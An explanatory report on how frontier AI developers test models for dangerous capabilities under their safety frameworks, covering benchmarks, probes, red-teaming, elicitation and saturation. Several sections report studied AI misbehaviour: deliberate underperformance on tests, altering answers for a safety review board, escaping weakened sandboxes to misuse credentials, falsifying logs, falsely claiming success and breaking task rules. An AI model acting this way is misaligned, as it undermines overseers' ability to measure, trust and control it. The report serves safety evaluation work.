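# How frontier AI companies combine static benchmarks, probes and red-teaming in their safety frameworks

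## What a frontier safety framework decides, and on what evidence

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company commits to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and to adding safeguards, holding back a release or stopping development if it finds them. These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's other policies cover lesser harms.

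METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability when they test it. The practice began voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a voluntary framework, but the law now covers part of it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI wrote a separate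 document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules.

The companies' frameworks are recent and have been revised often. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates that company's first version to 17 May 2024, the same month in which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and version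 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind has been on version 3.1 since April 2026. In its May 2026 legal-compliance document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described newer practices, including a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

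### From a threat scenario to a release

A safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause a catastrophe with an AI model's help, or how a model could cause one by itself. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, testers can measure the ability involved, the harm is severe, people could not have caused it in that form with older tools, and it is immediate or has no feasible remedy. OpenAI judges that biological weapons meet all five. The next step is to turn the threat model into a level of ability. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company studies the paths to severe harm, then works out the least a model must be able to do to play a part in one, which it calls a Critical Capability Level.

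OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human involvement when connected to the right equipment. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold comparable to "High" for models that help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets one, for models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

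All of these are claims about how much more a person could achieve with the model than without it. No test given to a model measures that directly, as OpenAI acknowledges when it describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies". Most of the difficulty in the rest of the subject arises because the threshold concerns a would-be attacker, while the score concerns a model's answers.

OpenAI runs two kinds of test. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated, and for each one the company sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. Its "deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and involve work by human experts, wet-laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. The biology questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes.

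Both kinds depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. OpenAI tests at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available (a scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it. Google DeepMind instead builds in a margin with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

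A company hopes these tests will give a rule-out result, one low enough to support the claim that the model is below the threshold. A high score does not necessarily show that the model has reached it. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold but cannot establish that a model has reached it, and that it has treated models as over the threshold merely because it could not show that they were under it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning. Based on internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, then an upcoming model, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity.

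The test results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or call for a deep dive. If the model is at High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. If it is at Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, and the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. A second report then lists the routes to harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The panel makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can act without the panel if necessary. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Google DeepMind follows much the same sequence, calling the steps inherent risk, mitigation, residual risk and acceptance.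 When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders usually learn the outcome from the system card, the report on safety tests and conclusions that a company publishes with a model.

The decision also depends on factors other than testing. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and whether a rival's public model already offers the same ability with weaker protection. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remains more protective than that developer.

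Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as acceptable to release without further evidence about its safeguards. The framework therefore relies heavily on the early tests, because a mistakenly low score removes the requirement for later checks, while a mistakenly high one wastes the company's time and money.

### Ability, propensity and safeguards

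OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers cases such as a student with some laboratory training who wants to produce a known pathogen. Before releasing a model that this student could use, a company needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards hold, and it needs more than one kind of test to find out.

To measure a model's ability, testers remove its refusals. They can put biology questions to a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They can also run an uplift study, a trial that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. A refusal would spoil either measurement, because the company could mistake it for a lack of ability when a user might still find a way around it.

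Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do, and testing it needs a different set-up. Testers might have the model act as a laboratory agent that can order supplies, send it requests that begin to look like the ingredients for a weapon, and see whether it places the orders, declines, or alerts somebody. They might also add a memo to a set of biology questions saying that high-scoring models will face restrictions. A drop in the score would suggest sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In both cases the testers vary the circumstances and watch what changes. By then they have already estimated how much virology the model knows.

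Testing safeguards means attacking the product as the student would meet it, with its refusal training, filters and account checks switched on. OpenAI's suggested measures include how much effort a team of attackers needs for each success, how many harmful exchanges the monitoring catches and how many harmless ones it flags. They also include how quickly staff can close a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of phrasing or disguising a request that gets past the refusals) and whether attackers can keep opening new accounts unnoticed. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also dropped its earlier method of rerunning the ability tests with the safeguards on, calling it "flawed". It doesn't explain why there, but a likely reason is that a model can refuse every plainly worded question on a fixed list and may still answer when the student rephrases one.

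Any combination of answers is possible. A model may have dangerous knowledge, behave well with ordinary customers, and still fail to resist the first determined jailbreak. One answer can also distort another. In sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms on a test, so a bad propensity makes its measured ability look reassuringly low. OpenAI says it would respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, by working from a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

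Google DeepMind lists propensity as a factor in accepting some risks but not others. The list covers propensity for risks from automated AI research and from misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend). For misuse, the factors include the strength of the safeguards and the scope of the release, but not propensity. This makes sense, since a human attacker supplies the bad intention and the model need only be useful. But it leaves out the student who benefits because the model hid its ability from the testers, so propensity still has some relevance even in biology.

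### Four ways of testing

A static evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on each model. It is called a benchmark when people use it to compare models. OpenAI's scalable evaluations are largely static. Static evaluations are easy to repeat, and testers can compare scores from one year to the next, at least until saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

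In an indirect test, the experimenter infers a property that the model is not openly asked about. For example, the test with the memo about restrictions appears to be about biology, but the experimenter is looking for sandbagging. Indirect tests may also have fixed items and a fixed scoring rule, so they can overlap with static evaluations, but their results are interpreted differently. A correct answer about virology directly demonstrates some ability in virology, whereas a change in score between two settings is only indirect evidence of sandbagging and could have other explanations. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

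An activation probe measures a model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers record the activations for labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then scores how closely the activations for new text resemble one group or the other. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which a tester with only a chat window does not have.

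OpenAI already uses probes for live monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes form the first layer, followed by reviewer models that read the reasoning and tool use, and then investigative agents that go through whole transcripts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) calls the probes "activation classifiers" and reports that they inspect every token the model produces. A probe used this way is a safeguard and needs testing like any other.

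Red-teaming is an adaptive search, by people or AI systems, for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or failures of safeguards. When a model refuses a request, red-teamers change their approach and try again, so no two efforts are alike and they don't produce a score that can be compared directly across models. Red-teaming can also target systems other than chat products. For example, OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the closed environments in which it trains new ones. OpenAI uses the term in different ways. Its 2025 framework lists expert red-teaming among the ways to check a model's ability, while *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term only for stress-testing safeguards.

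That last document also uses "probing" in another sense. In "subject-matter expert probing", OpenAI invites specialists to try their own scenarios on a model and grade how useful it was. "Probe" can therefore mean a classifier on internal activity, an indirect test of behaviour that conceals its purpose, or an expert's hands-on trial. "Implicit probe" is a descriptive label for the indirect test, not an official term. It does not appear in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which uses "probe" only as a verb, or in the chapters of Google DeepMind's framework on assessing and mitigating risk. The relevant passages in those two documents are under propensity, sandbagging and misalignment.

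## Static evaluations as a first screen for dangerous capability

Companies can run static evaluations automatically on every version of a model, so these tests usually come first. They separate models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous from those that need a closer look. The virology test in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is a good example because readers can follow it from the threat to the score.

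### From a threat to a score

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) threshold concerns a person with roughly an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release a biological weapon. The company assumes this person would need help through a long series of steps that take skill and often go wrong, and it looks for the steps where people are most likely to get stuck.

Anthropic worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two consultancies, Deloitte and Signature Science, to turn some of those steps into two long tasks, one on influenza and one on a SARS coronavirus. In each task, the model has to write the laboratory protocols and plan how someone would obtain the virus. It succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately.

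Anthropic then tries to get the best performance it can from the model by giving it specialised tools, letting it reason at length, studying its failures and rewriting the prompts to address them. It runs the test on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, including some helpful-only ones. It reports the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

Finally, the company compares that score with two cut-offs. A score below 50% rules out ASL-3 ability on this test, a score above 80% counts as evidence that the model has it, and anything in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on influenza and 90% on the coronavirus. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored higher on influenza, at 84.5% and 89%. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date, so a gap of five or ten points on this test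 is evidently a poor guide to which model is more capable.

Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" evaluations, which have only a lower cut-off. "Rule-in" evaluations set a higher bar and require consistent success on worrying tasks. Even when a model meets that bar, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision from all the evidence.

Other test sets compare the model's performance with that of human experts, or with the hours an expert would need to do the same work. The AI-research tests in the table help assess whether a model has reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which means it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. All the results are for Opus 4.6.

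| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology (VCT) | Pick every correct statement, and no wrong one, in questions with images | 48.3% | 22.1%, the average for experts |
| Creative biology | Answer unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms | 60.3% | 14%, biology PhDs on some of the questions |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | Fix 45 real software faults that take a person over an hour | 21.24 solved | 22.5 solved |
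| Kernel optimisation | Make low-level code run faster | 190 times faster | 100 times faster |
| Language-model training | Speed up the training of a small model | 34 times faster | 4 times faster, an expert's solution |
| Novel compiler, complex tests | Build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 65.8% | 90% |
| AI research suite 2 | Carry out scaled-down research projects | 0.6124 | 0.6 |
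| Cybench | Break into deliberately vulnerable programs | About 100% | No formal threshold |

The points of comparison vary a good deal in quality. SecureBio published the expert average for the virology questions, but its figure for creative biology comes from a preliminary trial on a subset. The research suite's score is an average weighted by Anthropic's view of how good each task is and how well it covers the skills its researchers need. The company also says the line between weak and strong performance on that suite is subjective.

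A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Anthropic counts a Cybench challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 tries. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ chance, or about 96%, of solving it at least once in 30. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's figures.

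Counting the best of many attempts is a fair way to measure a tool for hackers, since a hacker can usually see which attack worked. It suits biology less well, because someone with 30 different protocols may not be able to tell which one is right. Anthropic nevertheless reports its virology scores as "max of 5" figures. For the hard software problems, it used the average of ten trials, and Opus 4.6 finished just under the cut-off. Counting every problem the model solved at least once would almost certainly have raised the total, and might have put it over the cut-off.

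### Why companies screen with fixed tests

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argues for automated tests mainly because its testing has to keep up with its models. It explains that advances in reasoning let it improve them more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It still uses experts, partly to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

Because automated tests are fast, Anthropic could run its automated biology tests on many snapshots of Opus 4.6, including the final one. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials take much longer, so it ran those on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. The released model could have become more dangerous after that snapshot, but Anthropic compared the two versions' automated scores and concluded that their relevant abilities were similar. Developers can therefore use fast tests to justify applying a slower test's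 results to a later snapshot, as long as the fast tests are still sensitive enough to detect a change.

Testing many snapshots also guards against choosing one that understates the model's abilities in a particular area. Anthropic found that some snapshots were better at biology and others at cybersecurity or autonomous work, and it included all their scores in its final assessment.

Fixed tests also let a company compare a new model with one it has already examined thoroughly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from two months later, judges that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If a more capable model has already passed a full assessment, much of that work can carry over to the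 new one. But this reasoning holds only if a more capable model would score higher on the tests.

Repeating the same items can also reveal a regression, a loss of something an earlier version did well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure the new model resists them. If the prompts and grading are the same, a worse result points to a change in the model.

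These comparisons work best when the testers run both models side by side. OpenAI warns that scores in its older system cards generally aren't directly comparable with its latest ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. The choice of test items can also bias a comparison. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having automated attackers target past models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra. To see whether Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

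### What a pass and a fail can show

A low score can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold if the test measures something that every dangerous model would need. Anthropic argues that a model that cannot do most of the tasks in its second research suite would not meet expectations as an entry-level researcher. Passing the suite doesn't show that a model would meet them, because the job also includes planning a week's work, understanding what colleagues need and knowing when a simple solution will do. In biology, a would-be attacker with a good protocol must still obtain materials and carry out laboratory work, and Anthropic says it is unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

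The argument assumes that the tested skill is necessary. If a model is bad at designing DNA fragments but an attacker can find a suitable design elsewhere, a low score on DNA design rules out very little. The argument also assumes that the testers would have brought out the skill if the model had it.

An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance that its new model is above a threshold. Passing a test means scoring over the cut-off, which is the worrying result. Suppose also that 99% of models above the threshold pass the test, and so do 80% of the models below it.

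Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 300 above the threshold, 297 pass and 3 fail. Of the 700 below it, 560 pass and 140 fail. That makes 857 passes, of which 297, or about 35%, come from models above the threshold. Among the 143 fails, only 3 come from such models, or about 2%. In the notation of probability:

P(above | pass) = (0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35

P(above | fail) = (0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.02

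If the model passes the test, the company's estimate of the probability that it has the dangerous capability rises only from 30% to 35%. If it fails, the estimate falls to 2%. The test is therefore very good for identifying models that likely lack the capability, but nearly useless for detecting those that have it.

Now suppose the testers used poor prompts and gave the model too few tools, so that 20% of the models above the threshold fail. That makes 60 models from above the threshold and the same 140 from below, so 30% of the 200 failing models are above it. The company learns nothing from a fail, because models on both sides of the threshold fail equally often. In practice, poor prompts would probably hurt the weaker models too. If 35% of those failed instead of 20%, a fail would lower the estimate to about 20%, which is still much too high for an all-clear.

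OpenAI's framework aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, which was 99% in the example before the elicitation went wrong. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, which was 35%. Recall matters most for a rule-out test, because a false alarm only wastes the company's time and money.

Nobody knows the real values of these percentages, because nobody has a large set of models with known levels of danger on which to try the tests. Some evidence suggests that signs of expert knowledge trigger many more alarms than a direct measure of danger would confirm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study of a pre-release model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In every domain, the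 share of the model's help rated expert-level was above the researchers' 10% cut-off, ranging from 19% to 69%. A company that had stopped at these ratings would have treated all four domains alike. But when the researchers compared people's attack plans with and without the model, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Four domains and one model are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the expert ratings came from people, not from a fixed question set.

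OpenAI treated the two conclusions separately with Astra. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that at the time of its "cannot rule out" announcement in August 2026, OpenAI was still testing the model and had not classified it as Critical in cybersecurity. The company made that classification in the system card on 3 September.

### Why one elicitation gives only a lower bound

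Testers try only some of the possible prompts, tools and further training, so even a correctly graded score may fall short of what the model can do. On Anthropic's kernel task, for example, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold (the software around the model) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of an expert's work and a 300-fold speedup about 40, so changing the scaffold raised the result from under 8 hours of expert work to over 40.

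A better scaffold can matter more than a better model. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, includes a table that lists that model's best speedup as 399-fold and Opus 4.6 at its standard figure of 190-fold. Mythos Preview's result is more than twice that figure, but Anthropic had already obtained a higher speedup from Opus 4.6 with the experimental scaffold. The same table lists a best speedup of 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5, which is also above Opus 4.6's standard figure. Ranking these models by the standard figures alone would therefore underrate Opus 4.6.

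Most changes have smaller effects. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that the model carries out by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. But extra effort doesn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum, so testers who turn every setting up may miss the model's best performance.

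The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on what an attacker will be able to do. OpenAI says testers should adapt their effort to the access users will have, and should fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so a test without fine-tuning would measure a weaker model than an attacker could have. The company also watches for new elicitation techniques after a test and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

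None of these methods helps much if a model underperforms on purpose. GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI set it up to try.

### Saturation

Anthropic uses "saturated" for two different situations. Opus 4.6 solved almost everything on Cybench, so the benchmark can barely show whether another model is better. On the second research suite, Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement but is above the 0.6 cut-off, so Anthropic could no longer use the result to rule out dangerous capability. Opus 4.5 had already passed the cut-off with 0.604. The virology questions are in the same position as the research suite, since Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the expert average but still got over half of them wrong.

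By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated or passed most of its tests in all three main areas. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current tests, so it could no longer use them to track progress. In AI research, the model had passed most of the cut-offs, and the company planned to discontinue the first of its two test suites. In biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower cut-off on all six tasks in a computational set, and the company had already dropped older tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. For the higher biology threshold, which concerns help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, Anthropic said its automated tests were largely saturated, and it relied mainly on experts and uplift trials.

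Opus 4.6 still had room to improve on some of the AI-research tasks. It did worse than a human expert on the hard version of a forecasting task and fell well short of the cut-off on the complex compiler tests. According to the April card, Claude Mythos Preview later exceeded top human performance on every automated research task in the suite (*Section 2*).

By September, outside tests of OpenAI's models were also near their ceiling. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks both in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85% on the same groups. Only evasion left much room for improvement, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%. Despite Astra's perfect averages in the other two groups, Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to successful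 attacks on fully hardened targets.

Tests of safeguards also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in a web page or document to try to take over a model, because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

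In the invented example, saturation means that the share of weaker models passing the test rises from 80% towards 99%. A pass then leaves the estimate at 30%, and hardly any model fails, so the result rarely gives anyone a reason to change their mind. The test still costs as much to run, and its score looks as precise as before.

### Faults in the tests

A fault in a test can raise or lower a model's score. In a screening test, a lowered score is usually worse, because the company may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

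Anthropic found both kinds in its own AI-research tests when it had Claude compare the results of several models. The comparison revealed grading failures, formatting problems in submissions, and cases where the model broke the task's rules. In two parts of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly forbade. It also sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced new bugs, which lowered its score.

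Anthropic doubts that these faults change its overall assessment. It runs every evaluation 30 times, looks for failures, and in most cases reports the best result. It also did not use automated tests to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. The 30 runs protect well against an occasional crash, but they do not help when a grader rejects the same correct answer every time. Reporting the best result can also overstate a model's capability if the grader wrongly accepts a single run.

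Scores can also be inflated by contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in the model's training data, so that the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and Anthropic says contamination may have inflated that result. In cybersecurity, according to noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version covering June to August 2026. This gap hints at contamination, because the model may have had less exposure to the newer problems in training, but those problems may also be harder.

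Errors can go unnoticed until after a model's release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, on 22 September because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration. The same mistake could happen in a test for weapons or cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic also left one section of a customer-service test out of the Opus 4.6 card because the test's maintainers had not yet fixed loopholes that the company had reported.

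Under time pressure, Anthropic's teams also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It judged the risk insignificant for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That reasoning is a little circular if the model worked on the tools used to look for such evidence.

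People outside the companies often lack the details they would need to spot a fault in an evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares published reports with STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. For 16 of the standard's 23 criteria, at least one company had met the requirement in part or in full, so most of the missing information is of a kind that some company has published.

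### Harder tasks, longer tasks and better elicitation

Developers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests. OpenAI did this for its tests of how models handle harmful requests, replacing a saturated set with conversations based on cases where its existing models still gave poor answers. Anthropic says it is prioritizing harder cyber evaluations.

Making the test harder changes what both a pass and a fail mean. Suppose that in the invented example, only 20% of models below the threshold pass a new test, while 95% of those above it still do. A pass now raises the estimate from 30% to about 67%, and a fail lowers it to under 3%, so the new test is much better than the original. But if the company makes it harder still, so that only 5% of models below the threshold pass and 30% of those above it fail, a pass raises the estimate to about 86%, while a fail lowers it only to 12%. The test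 is then good for ruling the threshold in but poor for ruling it out, which is a reason to keep separate tests for the two purposes, as Anthropic does.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are closer to the actual threats. For catastrophic cyber risk, Anthropic treats its network challenges as key indicators because they cover an attack from reconnaissance to data theft. A model can excel at each skill and still lose track of the plan or be detected, so these tasks tend to leave more room for improvement than short questions do.

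They also lose some of the advantages of static tests. Anthropic and its partner Faculty.ai graded their computational-biology tasks on a continuous scale, so that the model could get partial credit for different approaches, and found that this complicated the grading. Experts from both organisations had to read many of the transcripts. A task that takes a person several weeks would be slower still, and a company could run only a few of them, so one lucky run or one bad grader would have a large effect on the total score.

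Better elicitation addresses the other weakness, that a dangerous model can fail because nobody gave it the right tools. It makes low scores informative again, so it is worth doing even on an old test. It doesn't fix a test that harmless models already pass, and it will usually make more of them pass. For example, the experimental scaffold that produced the 427-fold speedup on the kernel task gave Anthropic a more accurate idea of what Opus 4.6 could do, but it also raised the result past the level the company equates with 40 hours of expert work.

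To test AI research capability, Anthropic says it may build more long tasks, but it expects to rely more on expert judgement, as it already does in biology. The threshold for this capability concerns a whole job done over weeks and months, and no one has yet turned that into a fixed set of tasks that a machine can grade.

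## Indirect tests, and models that recognise a test

A model may be able to falsify a record or break into a server but never do either for an ordinary customer. To judge whether it would, a company needs evidence of the model's propensity. The easiest way to get some is to ask the model, but its answer is weak evidence. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model can describe its conduct reassuringly whether or not the description is true.

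A model's answers can also depend on who will read them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses a test in which a model fills in a private survey that will determine what it can do in a later deployment. The model must then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will refuse to upgrade the model if the answers look too power-seeking. The researchers check whether the model changed its answers in the copy. They ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had any safety training, and the paper reports a high rate of misaligned actions throughout the period studied.

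Watching what a model does is better than asking it, but if the scenario is obviously staged, the model may just be responding to the staging. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and OpenAI warned readers not to take its results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic still considered simulated high-stakes scenarios useful because they are likely to catch behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary pre-release testing.

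### A chance to misbehave

One kind of indirect test gives the model a routine task that it can finish by breaking a rule, apparently unobserved. Anthropic's Siren test, published on 24 November 2026, is a recent example. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes how two Anthropic researchers, Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani, put six Claude models to work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. The researchers left resources that would help with the task outside the permitted area.

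The researchers varied the model and how clearly they stated the rules. They counted attempts to reach the outside resources separately from actual misuse, and used the misuse to infer how willing each model was to cross a boundary to get its work done. Claude Mythos 5 misused the resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts, which suggests that some attempts came from a loose reading of what the task allowed.

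Anthropic had published a similar comparison two weeks earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2. It covered more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models rank in the same order as in Siren, but every rate is higher, probably because the scenarios or the definition of misuse differed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Exame also notes that the Siren rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, and that the models ran without the safeguards of the released products.

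The wording of the task affects what a tester can infer. In a test called Log Falsification, the model's instructions push it strongly towards a goal. It records values that exceed a required limit, and the testers see whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. Impossible Coding Task has no such push. The model gets a software problem that nobody could solve, and the testers see whether it claims to have solved it. A falsified log therefore shows what a model will do under pressure, while a false claim of success is closer to evidence of what it does without that pressure.

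### Paired prompts and deliberate underperformance

A model may misbehave because it misunderstood the rule, made a mistake, or acted on an incentive, and the rate of misbehaviour alone doesn't show which. To tell these causes apart, testers can run two versions of a prompt that differ in one detail and compare the results.

The standard way to look for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is to compare a model's scores under opposite incentives. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment. In the paired version, scoring below that level blocks it. The questions are the same, so an honest model should do equally well on both. If the score falls only when a high score would block deployment, the testers infer that the model is underperforming deliberately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found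 misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples late in o3's capability training and in 10.8% of samples from the released model.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats underperformance as a real concern for tests of dangerous capability. According to the summary in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might hold back because a person told it to or because it chose to. It could choose to because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it has a misaligned aim, such as improving its chance of deployment or reducing monitoring. Underperformance for any of these reasons would undermine a test result that appears to rule out a dangerous capability.

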